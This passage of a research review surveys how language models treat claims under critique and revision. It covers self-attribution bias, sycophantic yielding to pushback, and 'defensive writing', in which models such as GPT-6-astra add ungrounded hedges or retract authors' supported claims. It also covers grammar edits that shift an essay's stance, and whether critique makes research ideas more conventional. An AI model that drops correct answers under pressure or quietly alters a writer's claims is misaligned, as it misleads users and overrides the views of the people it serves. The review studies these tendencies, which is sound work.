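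Models also tend to be lenient when they score their own work. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) reports that six open-weight models were up to 26% more confident in their own answers than in identical answers from a user. *Self-Attribution Bias* (2026) found that ten frontier models often rated an action more favourably when the conversation implied that it was theirs, especially if they had just produced it. Communications of the ACM's *Self-Correction in Large Language Models* describes earlier work by Liangming Pan and colleagues, in which six models favoured their own output more strongly with each round of revision, though larger models did so less.

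This leniency seems to fade once someone offers a correction. In *Labels, Sources and Routes*, Satla and Nagaraj (2026) showed models the same answer labelled as their own or as another model's. Across 40 model versions, the "own" label raised ratings by about 0.1 points on a seven-point scale. But it made almost no difference to whether models fixed wrong answers. In one set of matched tests, 34 versions corrected every wrong answer under both labels. On harder public questions, accuracy for 18 versions differed by about a tenth of a percentage point between the labels.

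This fits the earlier result from Guey and Bougault, who tested models on drafts they had actually written rather than drafts labeled as theirs. The models rejected good fixes to their own drafts about as often as fresh models did. When models refused a fix to their own draft, 38 of the 39 reasons they gave cited a flaw in the fix, and the other was a preference for the original. All four models were mid-tier, and the fixes were small, such as adding a missing keyword, whereas models might resist changes to an argument more often.

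A model can be lenient when it critiques and oversensitive when it revises. The leniency may limit the damage, because a reviser that overrates every objection has few to act on. An instruction to find at least three faults would remove that protection and leave the oversensitivity in place.

### Do models give up what they doubt?

Yang and Jia (2025, *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*) studied how often models retract wrong answers without any critic. They gave three small models questions such as "Name a politician who was born in New York City" and kept the wrong answers that each model contradicted when asked separately. For instance, a model might name Hillary Clinton but correctly give her birthplace as Chicago in another conversation. When the models continued writing after such an answer, they retracted it at most 25% of the time.

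To see why, Yang and Jia trained a simple classifier to estimate from a model's internal activity whether the model treated a statement as true. Models tended to retract answers that scored low and keep those that scored high, whether or not the answers were correct. The link was causal, since models retracted more than 70% of all answers when the researchers pushed the activity towards disbelief, and nearly none when they pushed it towards belief. In one version of the test, Llama 3.1 8B retracted 97% of its wrong answers when pushed towards disbelief, but about half of the answers it retracted were correct.

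Doubt is useful only if models mostly doubt claims that are false. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) asked models factual questions, then let them abstain in a second phase. GPT-4o abstained on 85% of the questions it had got wrong and 65% of those it had got right. A large Qwen model abstained on 13% of the questions it had got wrong and 7% of those it had got right. Both abstained more often on questions they had got wrong, but GPT-4o would have lost most of its correct answers.

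Hu (2026), in *One Axis, No Brake*, proves that this problem limits any attempt to block bad revisions afterwards. A revision is harmful exactly when the first answer was right, so a filter for harmful revisions would have to identify which first answers were right. Hu measured how well models' own signals separated their right answers from their wrong ones, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Six model families scored between 0.64 and 0.89.

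Hu also tried to make models rely more on their own answers by altering the internal activity associated with being correct. The models then made fewer harmful revisions, but also fewer beneficial ones. In one case, Qwen2.5-7B correctly answered that an ice cube melts in a hand because heat flows from the hand to the ice, then switched after three peers chose the reverse. Making the model less likely to revise would have preserved that answer, but would also have prevented some good corrections elsewhere.

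*Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) found that peers who were unanimously wrong increased harmful revisions much more than peers who were unanimously right increased beneficial ones. This doesn't prove that the models gave the peers too much weight. Several independent opinions can be good evidence, and without a stated accuracy for the peers, we can't work out how much weight they deserved.

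Models are therefore likely to give up unconventional truths more readily than conventional ones, provided that they are less confident in the unconventional ones. A model that is confident in an unconventional truth should keep it under criticism about as reliably as a conventional one. None of these experiments sorted claims by how surprising an informed person would find them.

### Frontier models in 2026

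No published study appears to have repeated the comparison with an ideal observer on 2026 models. The nearest test, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026), put eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra, through about 760,000 short conversations. Each contained a question, an answer and a line of pushback. Matched conversations without the pushback showed how often the models would have changed their answers anyway.

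Most of the questions were moral judgements on 240 short stories. Huang and Zhang asked each question repeatedly to find the cases where a model's answers varied. On average across ten models, a fairly confident opposing opinion changed answers 40 percentage points more often in those cases than in cases where the model always gave the same answer. For a mild challenge that stated no opposing view, the difference was 37 points. Claude Opus 5's answers did not shift at all, while Claude Sonnet 5's shifted by 92 points on its ten most uncertain cases and by 17.5 points where it had been consistent.

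There were so many more consistent cases that they still produced about half of the changes in the most affected models. A developer who counted dropped claims might therefore find many conventional ones, even if the model had dropped a larger share of the uncertain ones. That count would not test the hypothesis, which is about the share of each kind of claim that is dropped.

Moral judgements have no agreed answer, so those results can't show whether yielding was a mistake, but results on a set of arithmetic problems can. When a user asserted the opposite answer to one of these problems, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave up wrong answers more often than correct ones, by 51 points, but Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up correct answers more often than wrong ones, by 16.5 points. Sonnet 4.6 usually reworked the calculation, while Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without showing any work.

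So an objection can help even when it is weak evidence, if it prompts the model to check. Arithmetic is easy to check, but a model cannot calculate whether continents move. When it has no way to check a claim, even a model like Sonnet 4.6 may judge by how plausible the claim and the objection sound, though nobody has tested this.

*Do LLMs have core beliefs?* (2026) found that some newer models resisted social pressure to abandon claims they had first defended firmly. The same pressure had worked on earlier models, but the newer ones gave way only after further argument. This resistance would offer limited protection against a critic, since a critique is mostly argument.

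Bad advice can hurt a model's performance even when the model has all the information it needs to reject the advice. Satla and Nagaraj had models navigate graphs towards a reward, with the complete map in view. GPT-4.1-mini reached the target in 153 of 192 attempts, but in only 127 when the prompt added directions to a poorer reward. Command A, a model from Cohere, fell from 136 to 100.

### Which tendency wins in a pipeline?

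The effect of criticism probably depends on whether the reviser sees the draft as its own. If the same model revises in the same conversation, it can see its earlier answer, and attachment to that answer should limit how far it yields to criticism, though this effect was weak in GPT-4o. If a fresh model gets the draft as someone else's, Kumaran and colleagues' results suggest that the attachment would disappear and the criticism would have its full effect. Separating the writer from the critic is a common remedy for self-praise, as in Anthropic's web-design loop, but separating the reviser as well might cause more true claims to be lost. This is an inference, since the experiment tested single answers rather than drafts.

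The source of the critique may also matter. In Kumaran and colleagues' experiment, the advice came from another model, and in Huang and Zhang's, it came from a user. In pure self-critique, the model writes both the answer and the objection. It might give the objection less weight because it wrote it, or might stick to it as it would to any other answer it has given. An experiment could settle this by presenting identical objections to true claims and labeling them as coming from different sources, but none of these studies did so.

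The form of the objection made a large difference in Huang and Zhang's tests. GPT-5-mini changed its moral judgements by 38 points when a user stated the opposite view with fair confidence, but by only 5 when the user mildly questioned the answer. Haiku 4.5 changed more under mild questioning (22 points) than when the user stated the opposite view (13 points). Critics in a revision loop more often point out weaknesses than assert the opposite, so a model's usual score for yielding to users may not predict well how it revises.

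Models also differ in how selectively they accept suggestions. *Wavering Oracles* (2026) compared three small models and found that SmolLM3-3B accepted suggestions whether or not they were correct, GPT-4o-mini resisted even correct ones, and Qwen3-4B came closer to accepting only the correct ones. In a critique-and-revise step, SmolLM3-3B would remove true claims when the critic was mistaken, while GPT-4o-mini would keep false claims that the critic had correctly flagged.

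Finally, a claim may be more likely to survive criticism if the draft includes the argument for it. Huang and Zhang gave Sonnet 4.6 an earlier turn with a correct arithmetic answer, either with the full derivation or with only the result. Pushback raised the rate at which the model abandoned the answer by 4 to 6 points with the derivation and by 17 to 32 points without it. The benefit was less clear on new problems, and against some challenges a derivation with an error in it also made the model less likely to abandon a wrong answer. An unconventional truth is supported mostly by its argument, so a model may be easiest to talk out of it when the draft states only the conclusion.

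## What happens to an author's claims when a model revises the text?

Besides keeping or replacing a claim, a model that revises prose can weaken it, limit it to the cases the authors tested, or add a note that the evidence does not prove it. In the closest study of this, Liao and colleagues tracked individual claims as models rewrote paragraphs from research papers. Some recent GPT models withdrew many of the authors' claims when asked to check the text rather than polish it. Most of the withdrawals that people checked were justified, but nobody sorted the claims by how unconventional they were.

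### Measuring defensive writing

Liao and colleagues call a change defensive writing when it narrows or questions an author's claim and nothing in the material the model had supports the change. Suppose an author reports in a paragraph that a method beat its rivals on one dataset and lost on another. Adding a sentence about the loss is ordinary caution, but adding a warning that the methods may have had different training costs is an ungrounded qualification, because the paragraph never mentions training costs.

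The researchers took 77 paragraphs from 20 computer science papers that first appeared before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, so no chatbot had helped to write them. The paragraphs averaged 128 words and compared the work with earlier research, listed its contributions, analysed results or discussed what the results meant. Twelve models rewrote each paragraph: eight OpenAI models from GPT-4o to GPT-6-astra, two Claude models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Grok 4.7. The researchers gave each model only the paragraph, a note on where in the paper it came from, and a request to revise it so that it would hold up under peer review.

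Another model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then coded the results without knowing who had written each text. It compared every sentence with the original paragraph and gave it one of seven labels. Three of the labels count as ungrounded qualifications:

- statements that the results do not show something
- doubts that the original does not contain
- vague limits such as "in the evaluated settings"

The remaining labels cover limitations that appear in the original, future work, claims, and everything else. The main measure is the number of ungrounded qualifications per 100 words. The coder also listed the 482 claims in the originals and classified how each rewrite treated them, using the six classes described earlier, from kept to dropped.

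The sentence labels seem reliable. When the researchers planted sentences of a known type, the coder recognised 97% of the ungrounded qualifications and mislabelled only 6% of the ordinary claims and limitations. The claim tracking is less reliable. On a sample of 762 tracked claims, the main coder found 11 retractions and two other models found 17 each, mostly because they distinguished weakening a claim from retracting it differently. All three found the most retractions in GPT-6-astra's rewrites.

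### Differences between models

The table shows ten of the writers, including the authors themselves.

| Writer | Ungrounded qualifications per 100 words | Claims softened | Claims retracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' originals | 0.04 | – | – |
| GPT-4o | 0.02 | 15% | 0.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.10 | 24% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.29 | 28% | 0.6% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 0.31 | 27% | 0.6% |
| GPT-6-astra | 0.94 | 38% | 7.9% |
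| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.10 | 15% | 0.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.05 | 12% | 0.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 0.05 | 8% | 0.2% |
| Grok 4.7 | 0.23 | 17% | 1.0% |

GPT-6-astra added about one ungrounded qualification per paragraph and softened or retracted nearly half of the authors' claims. Claude Opus 5.5 added almost none and changed about an eighth of the claims. Softening increased gradually over the GPT series, but retraction was rare until GPT-6-astra. The comparison is imperfect because the newer GPT models ran with high reasoning effort and Claude Opus 5.5 ran without extended thinking.

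One of the papers introduced ALTI, a method for tracing which parts of the input a model relies on. Its authors wrote that they expected better scores on some datasets because those datasets were simpler. GPT-5.5 kept this explanation and added only a phrase about "the evaluated configurations" elsewhere in the paragraph. GPT-6-astra replaced the explanation with a statement that the comparisons "do not establish that shorter inputs are inherently easier to interpret". GPT-6-astra retracted at least one claim in about 40% of the paragraphs that analysed results.

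Seeing only one paragraph of a paper, without the rest of its results, can't fully explain GPT-6-astra's caution. Liao and colleagues tested this explanation by giving the models a sheet for each of 16 papers, with the method and every reported result but none of the authors' interpretations. The models then wrote the paragraphs from scratch, with no mention of peer review. The gaps between models shrank, but GPT-6-astra still put at least one ungrounded qualification in every discussion paragraph.

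### Polishing and checking

The wording of the request mattered about as much as the choice of model. The researchers put the same paragraphs into prompts with different requests and tracked the claims again, this time with Claude Opus 5.5 using extended thinking.

| Request | GPT-6-astra: softened | GPT-6-astra: retracted | Claude Opus 5.5: softened | Claude Opus 5.5: retracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
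| Polish a conference submission | 11% | 0.0% | 7% | 0.2% |
| Maximise the chances of acceptance | 20% | 0.8% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Make it hold up under peer review | 33% | 6.0% | 15% | 0.2% |
| Address the concerns a reviewer is likely to raise | 33% | 9.5% | 15% | 1.1% |

When asked to polish the text, no model added more ungrounded qualifications than the authors' originals contained. Naming a reviewer's likely concerns had the largest effect, and led even GPT-4o and Claude Opus 5.5 to add some. Asking the models to maximise the chances of acceptance raised the same stakes but had a much smaller effect, so they seem to have responded more to expected criticism than to the goal of acceptance.

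Models added ungrounded qualifications even when the prompt didn't mention reviewers. When asked only to make the paragraph scientifically accurate, GPT-6-astra retracted 6.6% of the claims and added about 80% as many ungrounded qualifications as it did for peer review. The other two models tested, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, added about as many as for peer review. When asked to state each claim as strongly as the evidence warranted, GPT-6-astra retracted 3.1%. Under that instruction, a claim can be too weak as well as too strong, which may be why the model retracted fewer.

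A critique-and-revise step has the model check the text, so it would probably affect claims more than polishing does. But some requests to improve a text make its claims stronger rather than more cautious. *Paper Pilot* (2026) describes a test in which two models had to make paragraphs "more polished and compelling" for a leading journal. The paragraphs already contained suitable hedges, such as "may" and "suggests". In all 45 cases, the models made the claims stronger than the evidence allowed, by adding superlatives or removing hedges. Strict rules against this reduced the problem, but the models still removed some hedges.

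Published abstracts may show the same effect. *SciZoom* (2026) reports that hedging words became 22.8% rarer in machine-learning abstracts after language models came into wide use, while assertive words remained about as common. This fits with researchers using models mostly to polish their writing. But the study compared abstracts from different years, so it can't show who or what removed the hedges.

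### Three rounds of self-review

In the experiment closest to self-critique, each model acted as a peer reviewer of the paragraph, listed its main weaknesses, and revised it to address them. The model repeated this twice, each time starting from its latest version. The revision instructions prohibited new experiments, results, analyses and citations.

| Model | Retracted after round 1 | Retracted after round 3 | Dropped after round 1 | Dropped after round 3 |
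|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 10.8% | 10.2% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 18.3% | 19.1% | 9% | 30% |
| GPT-6-astra | 25.3% | 17.4% | 8% | 30% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1.2% | 4.6% | 9% | 24% |

After one round of review and revision, the three GPT models retracted between 11% and 25% of the authors' claims. Two of them, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol, retracted only 0.6% when they rewrote the paragraphs without first writing a review. In one case, the authors had written that their network had better stability properties, and the revision explicitly said that they made no such claim. Claude Opus 5.5 also added qualifications under the same procedure, but retracted only 1.2% of the claims.

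Claude Opus 5.5 stands out less when dropped claims are counted along with retracted ones. By that count, GPT-6-astra had lost 33% of the claims after one round and 47% after three, while Claude had lost 10% and then 29%. When these two models and GPT-5.6-sol only polished the text for three rounds, they dropped at most 2% of the claims.

Liao and colleagues do not count dropped claims as defensive writing, based on their reading of 12 of them. A disclaimer had replaced about a third. About half had disappeared because the model rewrote the paragraph as definitions and statements of scope after review comments asked for precision. One or two were coding errors. Much of the loss was therefore a side effect of answering the review, during which the paragraphs grew to two or three times their original length.

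The experiment's design made it likely that models would weaken or drop some claims. The reviewing model was told to find weaknesses and had no way to report that there were none. When a comment called for more evidence, the reviser could not supply any, so it could only dispute the comment, ignore it, or weaken or drop the claim. Because each model responded to its own review, the experiment cannot show whether the GPT models conceded more readily than Claude or wrote harsher reviews. It also cannot show whether a different reviewer would have preserved more claims.

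### Were the retractions justified?

Retracting an overstated claim improves the text. In the check described earlier, two doctoral students looked at this in the rewrites GPT-6-astra produced when asked to answer a reviewer's likely concerns. The students read the full papers without knowing who had written the rewrites. They judged all 46 claims that the automatic tracker had marked as retracted and 12 that it had marked as kept or softened. Both students found that the rewrite had changed 48 of these 58 claims.

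| Both students' view of the claim | Changed | Both judged the change warranted | Both judged it unnecessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overstated or contradicted by the paper | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| An explanation the results neither confirm nor refute | 15 | 6 | 4 |
| Supported by the paper | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| No agreement | 9 | 2 | 2 |

These results count against the idea that GPT-6-astra weakens or retracts claims indiscriminately. Half of the changes that the students could classify were to claims that went beyond the evidence, and both students approved of every change to those claims. They also approved of the ALTI retraction, because the paper had never separated input length from other features of the datasets.

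The students also found fewer retractions than the tracker's 46. Both saw a retraction in the 18 cases mentioned earlier, and at least one did in 28. None of the 18 involved a claim that both students thought the paper supported. By their reading, GPT-6-astra retracted roughly 4% to 6% of the authors' claims under this request, instead of 9.5%.

Some revisions were still mistaken. One paper claimed that plain-language summaries in the journal *eLife* simplify more, and its readability scores confirmed this, but GPT-6-astra replaced the claim with "authorship and length alone do not establish the degree of simplification".

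The explanations matter most for unconventional claims, because an explanation can be true even if the paper does not establish it. A careful reader of Wegener in 1920 could have accepted that the fossils on both sides of the Atlantic were real and still objected that they did not establish continental drift. Retracting the claim might have counted as warranted by the students' standard, but it would have removed a true claim. Eight of the 18 agreed retractions were of explanations, and nobody knows how many of those explanations were correct. The students also agreed less often about whether changes to explanations were warranted than about changes to overstated claims.

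The check also covered only single rewrites, so no person has examined the much larger losses under self-review. An automatic judge that saw a summary of each paper's evidence labelled as supported 37% of the claims that the GPT models retracted in the first review round. That figure is probably too high, because the same judge labelled about 14 of the 46 retractions in the students' sample (30%) as supported, whereas the students agreed that only four of the changed claims were. Liao and colleagues draw no conclusions from the judge's labels.

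The added qualifications fared worse than the retractions. The two students read 60 of them from rewrites by GPT-6-astra, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5. Both judged 36 redundant, meaning not wrong but telling a careful reader nothing new, often because the authors had already limited the claim. Both judged 16 warranted and 3 wrong.

These results may not generalize. All the paragraphs came from English-language computer science papers, where a typical claim is that a new method beats an old one, and each model wrote only one version of each paragraph.

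### What AI reviewers reward

If models also judge the revised text, their scores could encourage more qualifications. Liao and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Flash score the rewrites from 1 to 10. Both scored paragraphs higher when a model had rewritten them to answer a reviewer's concerns than when the same model had only polished them. For GPT-6-astra's rewrites, the average gain was 1.2 points overall and 1.8 for soundness.

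The two versions differed in more than their qualifications, so the researchers had Grok 4.7 delete only the ungrounded qualifications. Across 144 pairs, the overall score fell by 0.82 points on average and the soundness score by 1.12. The AI reviewers criticized the trimmed paragraphs for making broad claims or not discussing limitations. Some of the drop may come from lost content, since trimming usually cut about a fifth of the words and the score fell further when more words were cut. But the score still fell by 0.41 points in the third of pairs that lost the fewest words.

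The students had read the whole paper, while the AI reviewers saw only one paragraph and had instructions to judge whether its claims matched the evidence it presented. A caveat that added nothing for the students could therefore have been new information to the AI reviewers, so they weren't necessarily rewarding empty caution.

Four senior doctoral students read 20 paragraphs by GPT-6-astra, half of them polished and half written to answer a reviewer's concerns. They found the second kind harder to read (5.05 against 5.75 on a seven-point scale), whereas AI reviewers had rated the same kind of rewrite as clearer. The students also rated the authors as less certain in the second kind (3.38 against 4.35 on a five-point scale). They answered every comprehension question correctly for both versions, so the qualifications didn't hide the main facts. The contrast between human and AI readers is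 only suggestive, because there were just four students and the comparison used whole rewrites rather than trimmed pairs.

A similar difference appears in real peer review. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (Abdulhai, White and colleagues, 2026) compared about 18,000 reviews from the ICLR machine-learning conference. For each paper, it paired a review that a detection tool attributed to a person with one the tool attributed to a model. The reviews attributed to people were 58% more likely to list lack of clarity as a weakness.

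Other evidence suggests that AI reviewers prefer confident writing. In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR submissions, once in a confident style and once in a tentative one, without changing the scope of the claims or the evidence for them. The tentative versions contained 13.6 hedging words per 1,000, compared with 0.8 in the confident versions. Six models then reviewed the papers and consistently favoured the confident style.

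Both findings can be right because the edits differed in kind. The tentative papers used phrases such as "appears challenging" and "seeking to preserve", which make the authors sound unsure but give no information about the evidence. The qualifications that Grok deleted identified something the results had not shown. AI reviewers may score papers higher for stating limits and lower for sounding unsure, though nobody has compared the two kinds of edit on the same texts. The tentative papers also scored lowest on measures of factual consistency, so their content may have changed a little.

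AI reviewers also do not always reward attention to limitations. *LLM-REVal* (2025) found that three of them gave lower scores to papers about the weaknesses of language models than to matched papers on other subjects. A developer who used AI scores to choose between revisions could therefore select for both firm wording and added disclaimers, neither of which has much to do with whether the claims are true.

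### Essays and personal stories

Unlike research papers, essays and stories have no results to check a claim against, and revision can change what the writer thinks or appears to think. Abdulhai and colleagues had 100 people write about whether money leads to happiness, and gave 55 of them access to GPT-4o-mini. The share of essays that took no side was 69% higher among people who had the model write much of the text than among people without access to it. People who used the model only for information or advice wrote essays similar to those written without it.

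Heavy use was not randomly assigned, so the apparent loss of bold claims may have another cause. People with no strong opinion may have been happier to let the model write. Heavy users also had the model draft text, not just revise it, so the result may reflect how models write in the first place.

The same researchers had three models edit 86 student essays about self-driving cars, written in 2021, using an expert's comments on each essay. They compared the results with the students' own revisions. The models made larger changes than the students, and their changes shared a common direction, often towards favouring the cars, even when they were told to correct only the grammar, while the students' changes went in many directions. One student had concluded that the drawbacks outweighed the benefits and that "perhaps America is not ready". After a grammar edit by a Claude Haiku model, the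 essay said that America was not ready until it could introduce the cars efficiently and "truly reap their advantages".

This edit removed the "perhaps" and added enthusiasm, the opposite of defensive writing, but it still moved an individual's view towards one that seems common to the models. If the direction of change depends on what is normal for a model, revision could weaken an unconventional claim in one text and strengthen a conventional one in another. The researchers measured these shifts mainly by comparing numerical representations of the essays' overall meaning, and did not report how many conclusions had changed.

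Personal stories also lose some of their reasoning. In *Voice Under Revision* (van Nuenen, 2026), GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rewrote 300 first-person narratives. All three models moved all 13 measures of style in the same direction, towards longer words, fewer contractions and fewer uses of "I". They also used fewer causal words such as "because" and more abstract nouns such as "realization". The narrators came across as looking back on events they already understood, instead of working out what had happened.

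Asking the models to preserve the author's voice reduced the average change in style by 32%, but causal words still declined. Sometimes the request backfired. One writer had described becoming worried about a stranger online, and Claude added the line "Something inside me shifted," even though it had instructions to keep the writer's voice.

The decline in causal words could matter for unconventional claims, which depend on the reasons given for them. If a first revision trims the reasoning and keeps the conclusion, the claim will be easier for a later critic to attack. No experiment has followed a text through both steps. van Nuenen concludes that the rewrites changed form more than content, because they scored 0.84 to 0.90 for similarity in meaning to the originals, compared with 0.22 for random pairs. But such scores can miss a change in what a text asserts. For example, the tentative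 papers in the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues scored 0.998.

An older study, *Self-Reflection Makes Large Language Models Safer, Less Biased, and Ideologically Neutral* (Liu, AlDahoul et al., 2024), aimed to remove one-sided views. It tested whether small models of the time could review 600 responses about American politics and identify the partisan ones. GPT-4o-mini caught all of the partisan responses but wrongly flagged 12.3% of the moderate ones. Gemini 1.5 Flash caught only 44% of the partisan responses. The models did not rewrite anything, and the labels recorded partisanship, not accuracy. A revision loop that used such a detector would remove well-supported claims along with weak ones if they favoured a party.

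### Clinicians who edit AI drafts

People also add caution when they revise. In *Examine Clinicians' Modification of Hedging Language in Ambient AI Documentation*, Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2026) studied 62,811 sections of medical notes from the University of California's health system. Software had drafted the notes from recorded conversations with patients, and clinicians had corrected them. Where clinicians replaced text, they added hedging to 4,803 sections that had none and removed all of it from 3,135.

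The clinicians' replacements were also 43% longer on average than the text they replaced, so they would contain more hedges even if the rate of hedging stayed the same. The reported totals imply that the rate barely changed, from about 2.9 hedges per 100 words before editing to 3.0 after. The totals are harder to interpret because the word list also counted "or" and "if" as hedges. Individual substitutions are better evidence. Clinicians most often changed "likely" to "possibly" (71 times), and the reverse was not among the ten most common substitutions.

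Clinicians in earlier interviews that Zhou and colleagues cite said they "tend to hedge more in medicine", partly for legal protection. Hedging for legal protection resembles writing for an expected critic. But a clinician who changes "likely" to "possibly" has also seen the patient, and may know something the draft left out. A model that revises its own text without new evidence can only reconsider the information it already had.

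## Does critique make research ideas more conventional?

Critique can change research ideas a great deal, but the evidence on whether it makes them more conventional is mixed. Revised ideas were more alike in one study and more varied in another. Most of these experiments were scored by AI judges, whose novelty ratings often differ from those of experts. The studies measure novelty and variety, so they can help show whether critique removes unconventional content, but not whether that content was true.

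### How far one critique moves a hypothesis

*Auditing Pairwise Equivalence Judgments* (Byun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies a system that proposes hypotheses to explain unexpected findings in biology. Each hypothesis is a causal chain from a first molecular event, such as a drug blocking a receptor, through intermediate steps to the finding. Claude Sonnet 4.6 both proposes and critiques the hypotheses.

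A judge model split the critiques into 332 separate demands and found that the proposer conceded 61% of them by withdrawing, correcting or weakening a claim. The proposer answered 27% with a reason or evidence, partly addressed 9% and ignored 3%. The judge was told not to decide which side was right, so many of the concessions may have been deserved.

To find out what the critiques changed, the researchers fixed five opening hypotheses for each of four findings. They then reran the rest of the process five times each with no critique, one round and up to five rounds. The judge decided whether matching hypotheses from different runs described the same mechanism. Reruns always agreed without critique, but with one round they disagreed on 58% to 76% of mechanisms, depending on the finding.

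Because critiqued runs vary so much, Byun and colleagues took the disagreement between runs with different amounts of critique and subtracted the average disagreement between reruns of the same kind. By this measure, the first round of critique changed mechanisms by 34.5 percentage points more than rerunning did, and going from one round to five added 1.3 points.

Going by the reported figures, about 68% of hypotheses had a different mechanism after one round of critique than without it. Two runs with one round of critique each differed from one another almost as often, on about 67% of hypotheses. The critiqued runs would have agreed much more if critique had pushed every hypothesis towards a single textbook explanation. Critique seems instead to have produced varied explanations, though these may all have been conventional.

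The 1.3 points mean that hypotheses after five rounds differed only slightly more from one-round hypotheses than two sets of one-round hypotheses differed from each other. Later critiques may still have changed the hypotheses.

Most of the changes probably altered the core of an explanation. When the researchers themselves replaced the first event in a chain, the judge called the result a different mechanism 83% of the time, compared with 13% when they replaced a middle step. But the judge's criteria matter a lot, because the 83% fell to 38% when the judge had no written definition of "same mechanism".

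The experiment measured change in the mechanisms after critique, but nobody rated how conventional they were before and after, and nobody knows which were correct. The system could have been dropping unconventional mechanisms that were correct, unconventional ones that were wrong, or conventional ones.

Human researchers tend to have more specific reasons for changing an idea. Li and Chen (2026), in *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories*, reconstructed eight projects from what the researchers wrote or confirmed about them. In each, a particular result or paper caused the decisive change, which affected one part of the idea. One team wanted to generate text from tables with only a few hundred training examples. Their model easily learned to copy from the table but not to write fluently, so they replaced the writing half of the design with a pre-trained language model. These are eight selected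 cases, but they suggest why Byun and colleagues' hypotheses scattered. A critique without a new result can show that an idea is weak, but it gives less guidance on what should replace it.

### Do revised ideas become more alike?

If critique pushed research ideas towards a few safe choices, the ideas should become more alike. Two studies counted near-duplicates before and after revision and got opposite results.

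In *Budgeted Subset Refinement for Execution-Aware LLM Research Ideation*, Micah Zhang (2026) had a small Qwen model write rough ideas on ten topics. The system then refined either all the ideas it would return or only four per topic. In *Exploring Design of Multi-Agent LLM Dialogues for Research Ideation*, Ueda, Hirota and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4o-mini propose ideas on seven topics in AI, then criticise and revise them up to four times.

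| Study | Revision | Near-duplicate ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Zhang | None | 2% |
| Zhang | Four varied ideas per topic | 17% |
| Zhang | Every returned idea | 24% |
| Ueda and colleagues | None | 31% |
| Ueda and colleagues | One round | 23% |
| Ueda and colleagues | Three rounds | 15% |
| Ueda and colleagues | Four rounds | 14% |

None of the unrefined ideas in Zhang's study met its standard for a strong proposal, although refinement seemed to make the ideas more similar. Refining every idea produced about 22 strong, distinct ideas per run, and refining a varied selection produced about 24. The same small model wrote and scored the ideas, but judges from other model families also preferred the refined ones.

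The studies used different models and instructions, and Zhang tested refinement in general rather than critique alone. Both used software that converts each text into numbers and counts two texts as duplicates if their numbers are close enough. Byun and colleagues tested a similar method on pairs of hypotheses with different first events, and it classified only 8% of the pairs as different. Under Zhang's scoring criteria, proposals score higher if they name a dataset, a baseline and a metric, so refined proposals may have looked alike partly because they had the same parts.

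Variety is a poor measure of unconventionality, because a hundred ideas can all differ from one another and still be what any expert would have suggested.

*Enhancing Research Idea Generation through Combinatorial Innovation and Multi-Agent Iterative Search Strategies* (Chen and Zhang, 2026) compared ideas with published work and with each other. In the paper's system, a team of agents searches the literature, proposes ideas and scores them in a tournament. The winning ideas and the negative comments from the tournament go into the next round. About 13% of the resulting ideas had no close match among the ten most relevant papers, compared with 11% and 7% for two earlier systems. The ideas were also more varied.

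The novelty more likely came from the search for new literature than from criticism between agents. A single agent with the same search procedure produced more novel and more varied ideas than the team did, though the team's ideas won more often in the tournaments.

Over three rounds, novelty rose clearly in the second and slightly in the third, while variety peaked in the second. Chen and Zhang traced one idea by listing the methods, tasks and datasets it mentioned in each round. In the first round, 12% of these came from the previous version of the idea. The share rose to 43% in the second round and 78% in the third, a pattern they call path locking. Path locking keeps an idea close to its previous version, whether that version was odd or ordinary, so it doesn't in itself make ideas more conventional. But if the first critique makes an idea more ordinary, later rounds are unlikely to reverse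 the change.

### When the critic asks for feasibility

Critics of research ideas usually consider feasibility, and novel ideas tend to be rated less feasible. For *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024), Si, Yang and Hashimoto recruited more than 100 natural language processing researchers to write ideas and to review ideas without knowing their source. The reviewers judged the AI's ideas more novel than the experts' but slightly less feasible. *LDC* (2024) describes an idea generator with an adjustable weight on novelty. Raising the weight increased novelty scores and lowered feasibility scores.

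If the trade-off also works in reverse, a critic that demands feasible plans will make ideas less novel. A comparison in *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) gives this some support. It includes The AI Scientist, an automated research system that revises its ideas through self-reflection. AI judges gave scores out of 10 to this system's ideas and to ideas from a single prompt to the same model.

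| Model and method | Feasibility | Originality, judged from memory | Novelty, judged against related papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, single prompt | 4.38 | 6.38 | 5.36 |
| GPT-5.4, The AI Scientist | 7.90 | 4.69 | 5.81 |
| GLM-5.2, single prompt | 3.76 | 5.60 | 4.87 |
| GLM-5.2, The AI Scientist | 6.29 | 5.66 | 6.16 |

With GPT-5.4, The AI Scientist's ideas were much more feasible and much less original. With GLM-5.2, they were more feasible and about equally original. When the judges could see related papers, they rated The AI Scientist's methods as more novel with both models. So whether its ideas seem less novel depends on the model and on how the judges assess novelty. The two methods also use different prompts, so self-reflection may not have caused any of these differences.

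In a more direct test, Yu and colleagues used their own system to compare ideas developed over several rounds with ideas proposed in one step. The ideas developed over several rounds scored higher for novelty, but the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

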